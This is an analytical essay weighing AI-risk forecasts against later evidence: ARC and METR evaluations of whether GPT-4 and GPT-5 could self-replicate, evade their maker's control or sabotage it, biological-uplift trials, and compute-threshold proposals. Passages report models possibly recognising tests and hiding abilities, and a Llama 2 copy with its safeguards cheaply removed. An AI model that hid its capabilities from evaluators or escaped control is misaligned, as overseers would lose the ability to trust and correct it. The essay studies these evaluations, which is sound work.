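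Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, to test whether the model could copy itself to new servers, earn the money to rent them and avoid being shut down. An AI that could do all this would be very hard to get rid of. ARC connected GPT-4 to software that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. The testers then gave it smaller tasks that would be part of this, such as setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack against a particular person, or hiring a human online to do something it couldn't do itself.

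GPT-4 did badly in tests of whether it could "autonomously replicate and gather resources". OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model "is probably not yet capable of" doing so, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

The word "probably" was appropriate because ARC had not tested the final version or trained the model further for the tasks, as a determined user might. The test also came after the training run, which was what Tallinn feared. He wanted to build on ARC's work so that companies would test a model repeatedly during training.

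Still, if the finished GPT-4 could not keep itself running even with the testers' help, it is very hard to see how a half-trained GPT-4 could have ended the world. Tallinn put the risk at no less than 1% because he knew so little about the model, and OpenAI had learned much more about it by the time of the release.

A defender of Tallinn can reply that a risk has to be judged by what people knew when they took it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares GPT-4's release with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but wrote that their argument was complex and that further work was highly desirable. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people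 in charge did not know this when they went ahead with the test.

It was reasonable to ask for more certainty before the Trinity test, and the same could be said of GPT-4. But there was no real risk of the feared catastrophe at Trinity, and there was probably none with GPT-4 either. An advocate who counts GPT-4 as a narrow escape has no evidence that it was one.

### The model that OpenAI released

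Häggström's paper is dated 6 August 2025, the day before GPT-5 came out, and is about whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could justify releasing the model. Häggström, a mathematician, compared Altman to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He feared a model able and inclined to take control of the world from humans.

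Häggström gave no probability for GPT-5. He calculated that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, but he was wary of resting the case on a tiny number multiplied by a huge one. He thought the companies should have to show that the risk was small. Aaronson had said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development. Häggström pointed out that a company can't apply such a limit to each new model separately, because at 2% a release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

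GPT-5 came out the next day and was an anticlimax. Altman had promised that using it would be like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. GPT-5 sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned at length before answering, but this switching broke down on the first day, making GPT-5 seem less intelligent than it was. Many users found it only slightly better than what they already had. Some missed the warmth of an older model, GPT-4o, so much that OpenAI brought that model back for paying customers within days.

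The safety findings were less of an anticlimax, though they were mostly reassuring. In the system card, the testing report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as a high biological and chemical risk, as a precaution. It did not consider the model a high risk for cyberattacks or for improving AI systems on its own.

METR, which grew out of ARC's testing team, separately assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving outside its maker's control, or by sabotaging the company that built it. It concluded that all three were unlikely. It based much of its reasoning on GPT-5's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put this at about 2 hours 17 minutes for software tasks, a figure it later revised upwards. A model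 that fails half the tasks a programmer can finish in an afternoon is unlikely to be able to run an AI laboratory or evade its maker's control.

Häggström thought people could rely very little on tests like these. No finite set of tests covers everything that millions of users will try, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A clever enough model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, so testers have to assume the model is honest when that is what they are trying to establish. This was a real concern with GPT-5, whose written reasoning sometimes showed that it suspected a test.

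But Häggström conceded that testing "seems to have worked" up to then, meaning that no released model had caused a society-wide disaster. He thought this was because the models were too weak to challenge the procedure. He is probably right, which implies that the models before GPT-5 were not dangerous in the way he feared. GPT-5 was then released to hundreds of millions of people, and no hidden ability to take over the world came to light, so METR's conclusion about this model has held up.

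### Whether this was the GPT-5 they meant

When people said "GPT-5" in 2023, they usually meant the model that would come out of the next very large training run. They expected that run to use far more computation than GPT-4's, just as GPT-4's had used far more than GPT-3's.

Tallinn counted risk in tenfold increases of computation, and by that measure GPT-4.5 was a more relevant test than GPT-5. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a much larger successor to GPT-4 and released it in February 2025 to a muted response. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 did. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from teaching the model to reason.

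The answer is different when the models are compared by capability. On METR's original scale, GPT-3 had a time horizon of about nine seconds and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes, more than thirty times as long. GPT-5's was roughly twenty-five times as long as GPT-4's. These figures cover only software and similar tasks, and the early ones are rough, but they suggest a step of about the size that Yudkowsky had described. It felt smaller because OpenAI had released the improvements in stages. By August 2025 users were comparing GPT-5 with o3, a reasoning model released that April, and few remembered what GPT-4 had been like in March 2023.

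If that is right, then Yudkowsky's condition was more or less met, and his claim about self-awareness applies. That claim is hard to score because no accepted test for self-awareness exists. Many people would still say that GPT-5 is probably not self-aware, but he questioned whether they could justify saying so. Nothing about the release refuted him. At least one company, Anthropic, takes the uncertainty seriously and began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. The release did not test his forecast about superhuman AI, because GPT-5, given its record on METR's tasks, was not smarter than humans in the sense he meant.

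Tallinn gave a number, so the release can count against him, but not by much. If a listener at first trusted his 7% and the 0.1% of the calm forecaster in the earlier calculation equally, one harmless tenfold increase lowers their trust in the 7% only from 50% to about 48%. The upper end of his range loses more credibility. Someone who first thought 50% and 1% equally plausible as the risk per step should give the 50% figure about a one-in-three chance after one harmless step, and one in five after two. Tallinn's range was so wide that a few years without harm could rule out much of it and still leave a frightening estimate.

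His other statements were of mixed accuracy. He had said that tenfold increases were taking 6 to 18 months, which implied between one and five of them before GPT-5 appeared. OpenAI's released models achieved about one, so 18 months was closer than 6. METR looked for the ability he feared most, AI that outdoes human researchers at building AI, and GPT-5 was not close to it. His guess that about a dozen organisations could attempt a GPT-5 type project within two years looks reasonable if we count everyone who had caught up with GPT-4, but too high if we count only the leaders.

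The critics' best evidence against Tallinn is his "fairly confident prediction" that everyone would die if the world failed to constrain large training runs. The world did not constrain them in the way he wanted, and humanity has survived so far. The prediction has no date, so strictly it hasn't failed. But a confident, undated forecast of death deserves less credit with each new generation of models, and Tallinn should not get credit for his careful range of odds when he also made this prediction.

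His own test for a false alarm was whether progress would level out. METR's measurements did not show that happening with GPT-5, although many people who were disappointed by the model in August 2025 thought it was starting. GPT-5 was about where the earlier trend would have put it, and later models have gone well beyond GPT-5.

### The verdict from the White House

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on social media that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, several companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser on AI, went further and said that the idea of imminent AGI had been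 harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

Both of them were judging forecasts of AGI, not whether the next model would be dangerous. These are separate matters, because a model far short of AGI could still help somebody make a weapon, and a system could reach AGI and turn out to be safe. OpenAI took its biological precautions because of that first risk, on the same day that users were calling GPT-5 a letdown.

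Sacks had a reasonable point about take-off. Tallinn's fear of AI that builds better AI is a version of the story Sacks was criticising, and that process should have produced a runaway leader rather than the close race of 2025. If it had already begun, its effects were not visible. But this is evidence about only one route to disaster, and only up to 2025. Krishnan's claim is weaker. A single product from a single company showed that AGI had not arrived by August 2025, but to disprove "imminent" AGI he needed to say how soon "imminent" meant. Some advocates had named years, and none of the best-known of those years had yet passed.

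The journalist Garrison Lovely asked 20 people who work on AI safety and governance what they made of all this, for an article in MIT Technology Review's series on correcting AI hype. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, his note on the piece, he explained that it began as a feature but became a collection of interviews, and that he couldn't fit everyone in. The people he named, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, were still worried. Interviews with the movement's leading figures can't show that their worry is justified, and people who have spent years on a danger seldom say it has gone away. But the interviews do help show whether GPT-5 was ever central to their case.

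GPT-5 disappointed its users, but that did not answer Bengio's and Russell's concerns. In May 2023 Bengio had suggested that a good start would be to ban systems that were more capable than GPT-4 and allowed to act autonomously. He had worried about what a powerful AI might do when it pursued its own goals. Companies were meanwhile giving their models more freedom to act.

Russell has long argued that the date doesn't matter. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in several decades, he says, nobody would propose waiting until the year before impact to start work on it. The comparison assumes that the threat is real, which the critics dispute, and nobody can forecast AI the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. It is still a good reply to Krishnan, because showing that AGI is further off than some people thought does not show that there is time to spare.

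## Two warnings with dates: Matt Clifford and Dario Amodei

Unlike Russell, Matt Clifford and Dario Amodei attached dates to their warnings in the summer of 2023. In June, Clifford, who advised the British prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, talked about the biological weapons and cyberattacks that models might make possible in two years. In July, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee about the risks, mainly biological, that he expected in two to three years. Clifford's period ended in June 2025 and Amodei's in July 2026.

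### Clifford's two years

Clifford was helping to set up a government taskforce on systems such as ChatGPT, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research with public money. In an interview on 5 June 2023, TalkTV asked him about the extinction statement, which had come out less than a week earlier.

The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* quotes his answers at length. He thought the signatories were worried about the creation of "an intelligence that is greater than humans", which he distinguished from nearer risks that he called "actually pretty scary". His date applies to the nearer risks. He said biological weapons or cyberattacks could pose threats that "could kill many humans – not all humans", based "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years' time".

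In that sentence, Clifford was forecasting what AI models would make possible within two years, by June 2025. He gave no date for any deaths, and no probability.

Several headlines attached Clifford's date to the killing instead of to the models. The Independent's was *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*. McShane (2023), writing for the radio station LBC, used *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and ‘kill many humans’*, which keeps the step between the models and the killing, as does the headline in The Irish Times. Verdict, a technology site, wrote that society might have just two years to save the world. Someone who remembered only The Independent's headline would have looked for mass deaths by June 2025, found none, and concluded that Clifford was wrong.

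The headlines also left out his hedges, including "not all humans" and his remark that two years was at the "bullish end of the spectrum" for computers to overtake human intelligence, by which he meant that it was among the shortest estimates.

His answer about extinction was reported least accurately. TalkTV asked him for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and The Irish Times and The Independent both quote him as replying, "I think it is not zero." Verdict reported that he had put the chance at "zero", which is almost certainly a mistake and reverses his meaning. He neither predicted extinction nor ruled it out, so his defenders shouldn't cite Verdict's figure as proof of his moderation.

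A day later Paul Scully, the minister for technology, told a conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI was already doing. The Independent presented this as a response to Clifford, who had talked about weapons in human hands and had also said AI might cure diseases.

Clifford said that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the news service of the IET, an engineering institution. He wrote on Twitter that the short-term and long-term risks were both real, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He did not take back the remark about two years, so it's fair to hold him to it as he worded it.

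Clifford's weakest claim, which has attracted less attention, was made on TalkTV, where he said people could use AI "today" to create new recipes for biological weapons. He didn't hedge the claim, and it could be tested immediately. The evidence from 2023 and early 2024 is against it, at least if he meant recipes that would work.

In any case, Clifford was an odd person to accuse of alarmism. He later wrote the British government's 50-measure plan for expanding its use of AI and became an adviser to Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. In June 2025, the month the two years in his warning ran out, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025) reported that he was leaving that post for personal reasons.

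### Amodei's two to three years

Amodei's warning is more precise. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term, which he defined as two to three years away. He said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts. He explained that some steps in causing biological harm require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably".

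He then extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years. He warned that "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", there was "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". This could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

This is again a claim about capability rather than a prediction that an attack will happen. It has a range of years, a rough probability and a condition, which makes it one of the more carefully hedged warnings of 2023.

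Amodei was less careful when he spoke. According to the hearing transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), he repeated the sentence about the missing pieces in his opening remarks without the condition about guardrails. Later in the session he said that the biological risks were "likely to come in two to three years". That is a stronger claim than a substantial risk, which might be one in five, because "likely" normally means more than one in two.

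Amodei used both "substantial" and "likely" on the same afternoon, and the difference affects how much trust he would lose if the capability failed to arrive on time. Suppose that "substantial" means 30%, that a sceptic would have said 5%, and that a listener trusts the two equally at first. If the forecast fails, the listener's trust in Amodei falls from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%. If "likely" means 60%, it falls to about 30%.

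Other people shortened his timetable further. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave it as "in as little as two years", which is accurate but leaves out the later end of his range. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the dangers might come even sooner than two years. He also told the three witnesses they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei answered that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. Bengio, another of the witnesses, said it could be a few years or a couple of decades.

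Amodei based his date on the speed of progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was multiplying by 2 to 5 each year, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply to a combined growth of between 6 and 20 times a year. Over his period of two to three years, the total growth would be between about 32 times (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000 times (three years at the fast one).

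A range that wide is not much of a guide. A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't show how much more computation it takes before a chatbot can help an untrained person in a laboratory. For that, Amodei relied on Anthropic's study, which he described to the Senate only "at a very coarse level of detail", offering private briefings to any senator who wanted one. There are good reasons not to publish a list of the difficult steps in making a weapon, but outsiders therefore had to take the company's word for what the models could do in 2023, and they still cannot say exactly which pieces were missing.

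### What the developers concluded about their own models

The companies' own assessments are the best evidence for both warnings. In May 2025, about two weeks before Clifford's period ended, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, reported that it was the first model Anthropic had placed at AI Safety Level 3, on a scale loosely based on the American government's biosafety levels. All its predecessors had been at level 2.

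Nolan described models at level 3 as powerful enough to pose significant risks, such as helping to develop weapons. But Anthropic said it had not established whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI followed within two months. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the "High" level of risk under the company's rules. The concern was "novice uplift", meaning that AI might help people with little scientific training make dangerous weapons. He worried more about people copying threats that experts already understood than about AI inventing new ones, which he did not yet expect. In July OpenAI applied the "High" rating for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could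 carry out tasks on a computer. It too called this a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

In the summer of 2025, when Clifford's two years had just ended and Amodei's period was beginning to run out, two leading companies were saying that they couldn't rule out what the two men had described. By June 2026 Anthropic had written, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out", but it isn't quite what Amodei had warned of. He feared that many more people would become capable of an attack, whereas well-resourced groups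 were always the most likely to manage one.

None of this is independent proof, because the companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide how much of the data to publish. Anthropic was also judging a forecast by its own chief executive.

A company has mixed incentives when it gives its own model a frightening rating. The rating can be good advertising, since it suggests that a model that might help to build a weapon is very clever. But the stricter safeguards that come with it cost money, annoy legitimate biologists when they block harmless questions, and attract regulators' attention. A company that wanted only to look impressive could find a cheaper way. Two fierce competitors also came to similar conclusions within weeks of each other. That is some evidence that the ratings were more than advertising, though it would be stronger if the companies had not been using similar tests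 and reading each other's reports.

A more serious problem is that precautionary ratings change when a company loses confidence that a model is safe, which can happen well before the model is dangerous. They may even change because the old tests have become too easy to reveal much. This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, because a company that waited for proof of danger would act too late, but it makes the ratings a poor way to judge whether the danger has arrived.

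High scores on these tests also don't establish that a model would help a novice. Many of the tests use written questions, and by 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on several. But a model that answers an expert's question correctly may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and has never worked in a lab.

### Early attempts to measure uplift

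Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without AI, which the most widely discussed experiment of 2023 did not have.

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues gathered 17 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. They asked the participants to pretend to be terrorists and find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Each participant used two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Meta had trained one to refuse dangerous requests, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that other developers had altered to answer nearly anything. The participants were told to make their evil intentions obvious, and 11 of the 17 followed that instruction.

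The ordinary version almost always refused, while the altered one almost always tried to help. Nobody got everything they would have needed in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. The organisers, who knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, could get all the key information from the altered model in under an hour.

The experiment showed that Meta's safeguards offered little protection once anyone could download the model. Training Llama 2 had cost millions of dollars, and Gopal and colleagues estimated that removing its safeguards cost about $200. But all the information was already public, and no group worked with the internet alone, so nobody can tell how much of the participants' progress was due to the AI.

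Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that they had never claimed the model offered secrets, only that it made hard material quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to try something that looks feasible. This is plausible, and most people who have used a chatbot to learn something will recognise it. But it is a hypothesis about uplift, and the study had no control group to test it. An afternoon's study of 17 people was also far too little evidence for their conclusion that releasing future models "will trigger" the spread of the ability to acquire such weapons.

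The gap annoyed defenders of open-weight models. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on their side, checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that proposed restricting such models. The best evidence it found was Anthropic's statements about data that no outsider could see. The other citations ultimately relied on a single experiment, which also had no control group.

Two studies in early 2024 included the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams spend seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts judged the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

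In OpenAI's larger study, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10 for accuracy. The average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

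These results are the main reason for thinking that Clifford was wrong about what AI could do "today" in June 2023. They agree fairly well with what Amodei told the Senate about the models of that year. They could not test the part of either warning that gave a date. Because they came from studies of planning, they could also overstate the danger, since a good plan on paper does not show that anyone could carry it out, or understate it, since they would miss any help that a model gives in the lab.

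### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best test so far took place almost exactly when Clifford's two years ended. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory in Massachusetts between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals but no instructions, so they had to work out how to do the tasks and which of the supplies on the shelves they needed.

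A statistician with no other role in the study assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial ran with the companies' safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous exchanges, switched off. This matters for scoring Amodei because his written warning was about what AI would be able to do without guardrails. It also means the filters can't account for the trial's results.

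The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to show that AI helped or hindered.

The results on single tasks were slightly better for AI. At growing cells, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap was larger, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session. The group with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them more people got through with AI than without. This is much weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because the steps follow one another and the same people are counted again at each.

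After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled the tasks. With it, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 times (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 times. They put the probability that AI helped at all at roughly 85%.

That interval is wide because the work was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish them, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate for the three central tasks was 1.32, which would mean six or seven successes instead of five. A trial of this size could not have detected that difference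 reliably.

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. The experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and the advocates' fears in 2023 implied an effect at least that large. But the trial doesn't show that AI was useless, and critics who quote only the 5.2% and the 6.6% leave out most of its findings.

What happened in the laboratory helps explain why. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in one of the harder tasks they often recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better than people who used it less. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful than they had at first, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot.

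The models available to the participants included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under stricter safeguards. Before releasing it, Anthropic had run a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, which was one reason the company couldn't rule out the danger. The two results may both be right, because writing a convincing plan and doing the work are different skills, but they suggest that tests on paper overstate how dangerous AI is in the hands of a beginner.

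There are several reasons not to treat the trial as conclusive. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the lab work itself. It simplified some of the tasks. Its participants were beginners, and the results may not apply to a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. Hong and colleagues warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design.

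The trial also may not have tested what Amodei was talking about. His premise was that some of the necessary knowledge isn't on Google, yet five people in the trial completed the central tasks using only the internet. Either the internet is more useful than he thought or, more likely, the tasks did not include the steps he had in mind. Since Anthropic never published those steps, the trial can't settle the matter.

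The trial is close to ideal for judging Clifford's warning because it used models from the middle of 2025, the time he had spoken about. Those models could give beginners some help, probably modest, but no one has shown that it amounted to the ability to kill many people. His warning was right about the direction and, on this evidence, too early.

For Amodei, it covers only the near end of the range. After two years, AI without filters was not filling in all the missing pieces for novices, and "likely to come in two to three years" looked doubtful. The models of July 2026 were considerably stronger, but no comparable laboratory trial of them appears to be public. The evidence for the third year is mostly statements by developers, including his own company. His written forecast of a "substantial risk" is therefore unconfirmed, but critics can't say it failed either, because nobody has measured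 whether it did.

### No attack so far

Investigators have not publicly attributed any mass-casualty biological attack to help from AI, either within the two men's periods or since. People planning violence have consulted chatbots. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel there on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He killed only himself, and the attack was not biological. The cyber half of Clifford's warning looks stronger after AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, but those intrusions came a year after his date and are not known to have killed anybody.

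The Independent's headline was wrong as a forecast of deaths. That doesn't show that Clifford's and Amodei's actual words were wrong, because a model's ability to help is only one of the things an attack requires. Somebody has to want to kill many strangers by this means, which very few people do. They also need money, equipment, materials and time, they must avoid attracting attention, and a great deal of difficult practical work has to go right. AI can make one of these easier without changing the rest.

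A few years without a successful attack may be only weak evidence about whether AI has raised the danger, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one group in the world makes a serious attempt each year, with a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with it. The chance of three years passing without a successful attack would be about 97% without AI and 94% with it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that AI had doubled the danger would still put it at about 49% after three such years.

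The same arithmetic counts much more heavily against the extreme version of the fear. If AI had made such weapons so accessible that ten groups tried each year, each with a 10% chance of success, there would be only about a 4% chance of three years without a successful attack. Unless the companies' safeguards were stopping most of those attempts, the absence of any attack is good evidence that AI has not made biological weapons easily accessible to large numbers of people.

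## Rules and release decisions that treated existing models as dangerous

Many critics who say that AI safety advocates cried wolf cite a proposed rule or a delayed release rather than a forecast like Amodei's. Since 2023, advocates have proposed several restrictions that would have covered models already on sale or free to download. The critics infer that the advocates thought those models were dangerous, but the models did no great harm. The critics' usual older example is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back for most of 2019.

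### Why the rules count computation

Most of these proposals rely on a compute threshold. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a company knows in advance roughly how much computation it will pay for, because computation is one of its largest costs. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommended such thresholds to the governments attending the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, partly because computation is easy to measure.

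A simple formula gives a fair estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to improve it. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

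GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations. OpenAI has never published the training computation for GPT-4. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute estimated it at about 10^25 operations in *Close the gates* (2023), an essay in favour of hard limits on computation.

### The Future Society's top class

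The Future Society's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP was about three years out of date when the organisation proposed it in September 2023. GPT-3 had passed it in 2020, and Llama 2-70B was trained with more than eight times that much compute.

In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), The Future Society advised the European Union on its AI Act. It meant the heaviest duties to fall on models that already existed, and it probably hadn't misjudged how far the industry had got. According to the report's summary, about ten providers already belonged in the top class, that of "cutting-edge" models. Some 14 belonged in the class below, and more than 400 others sold products built on such models.

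The summary describes the top class as posing "different and more severe challenges" than the others. It presents computation as a stand-in for the generality of a model's abilities until a better measure is found. It doesn't mention existential risk. The wording that critics circulate, about existential risk from seriously misaligned models, comes from the full blueprint.

That wording covers everything from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, a thousandfold range. GPT-3 is near the bottom, and nobody had yet trained a model at the top. It was wrong to say that a model at the bottom of the range could threaten humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, though the claim may have been reasonable for models at the top. GPT-4 took about thirty times as much computation as GPT-3, and it still did badly when ARC tested whether it could survive on its own.

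The description attached to the threshold is a claim about capability that was false for the weaker models in the class, though the threshold itself is not a prediction.

The standard for keeping a model in use, "absolutely trustworthy", was also impossible to meet, because no developer can prove that about any language model. Meta could not have recalled Llama 2 in any case.

### The allegation against Stop AI

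Stop AI allegedly once demanded the deletion of every model above 10^23 FLOP, but this remains unverified, and nobody seems to have produced a copy of the deleted web page.

The group does publish a proposal with a different threshold. It wants governments to immediately destroy any neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it gives as roughly GPT-4's level. The proposal is undated, but it cites a programming result for o3 that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

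That is 100 times higher than the alleged line, but the group also wants to lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP and gradually phase out everything above it. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, took about 500,000 times as much compute to train, and a modern AI chip performs 10^12 operations in about a thousandth of a second. The number may be a mistake, because Stop AI compares it with the power of IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011. Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, while a compute threshold limits the total for a whole training run. The group accepts that its cap could do great damage and argues that "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

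The group objects to models of GPT-4's class because they can perform many kinds of task, which "could in principle" lead to AI that automates its own development, and it says this seems possible "any moment now". METR later judged that even GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research to a catastrophic degree, so the warning was a false alarm for the models of the time. It was almost certainly sincere, because the group's members barricade company entrances and accept criminal records for it. They are on the fringe of the movement, and most advocates have never asked for anything similar.

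### Reporting, extra duties and prohibition

Governments set higher thresholds and required less. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which no publicly known model had reached at the time. A company planning to train a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about the training run, its protection of the model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about a month before xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

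The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though the developer may try to show otherwise. The legal publication Lawfare noted that this was roughly the computation behind the most powerful models when negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act in December 2023. The developer of a systemic-risk model may still sell it but, according to the European Commission, must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

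Some advocates wanted to ban existing models. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty under which countries would ban the development, possession and use of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. They would also regulate any model above 10^21 FLOP, which he called the "Danger Threshold". Even the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained with 84 times that much compute. GPT-4's training compute was about ten times the limit for the ban, so people would have had to stop using it, whereas the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have left it on sale.

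About two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a similar ban for new training runs. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests monitoring runs from 10^22 FLOP and setting a strict limit at 10^24.

| Rule or proposal | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it triggers | Models above it at the time |
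|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Reporting | None publicly known |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation and other duties | GPT-4, probably |
| The Future Society | 10^23 | Audits and security; withdrawal if trust is unproven | GPT-3, Llama 2-70B, GPT-4 |
| Miotti | 10^21, then 10^24 | Regulation, then a ban | Every Llama 2; GPT-4 above the ban |
| MIRI | 10^22, then 10^24 | Monitoring, then a ban on new runs | DeepSeek-R1 and others above the ban |
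| Stop AI | 10^25, later 10^12 | Destruction, then a phase-out | GPT-4's class; later almost every neural network |

### What a low threshold implies about its authors

A threshold can be an easy way to screen models without implying that every model it covers is dangerous, just as airports scan every passenger but expect to find a weapon on almost none. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, had misgivings about the American and European thresholds but called them, in one sense, a good-faith effort to avoid overregulation, because few existing models would meet them and the real targets were future models with unknown abilities.

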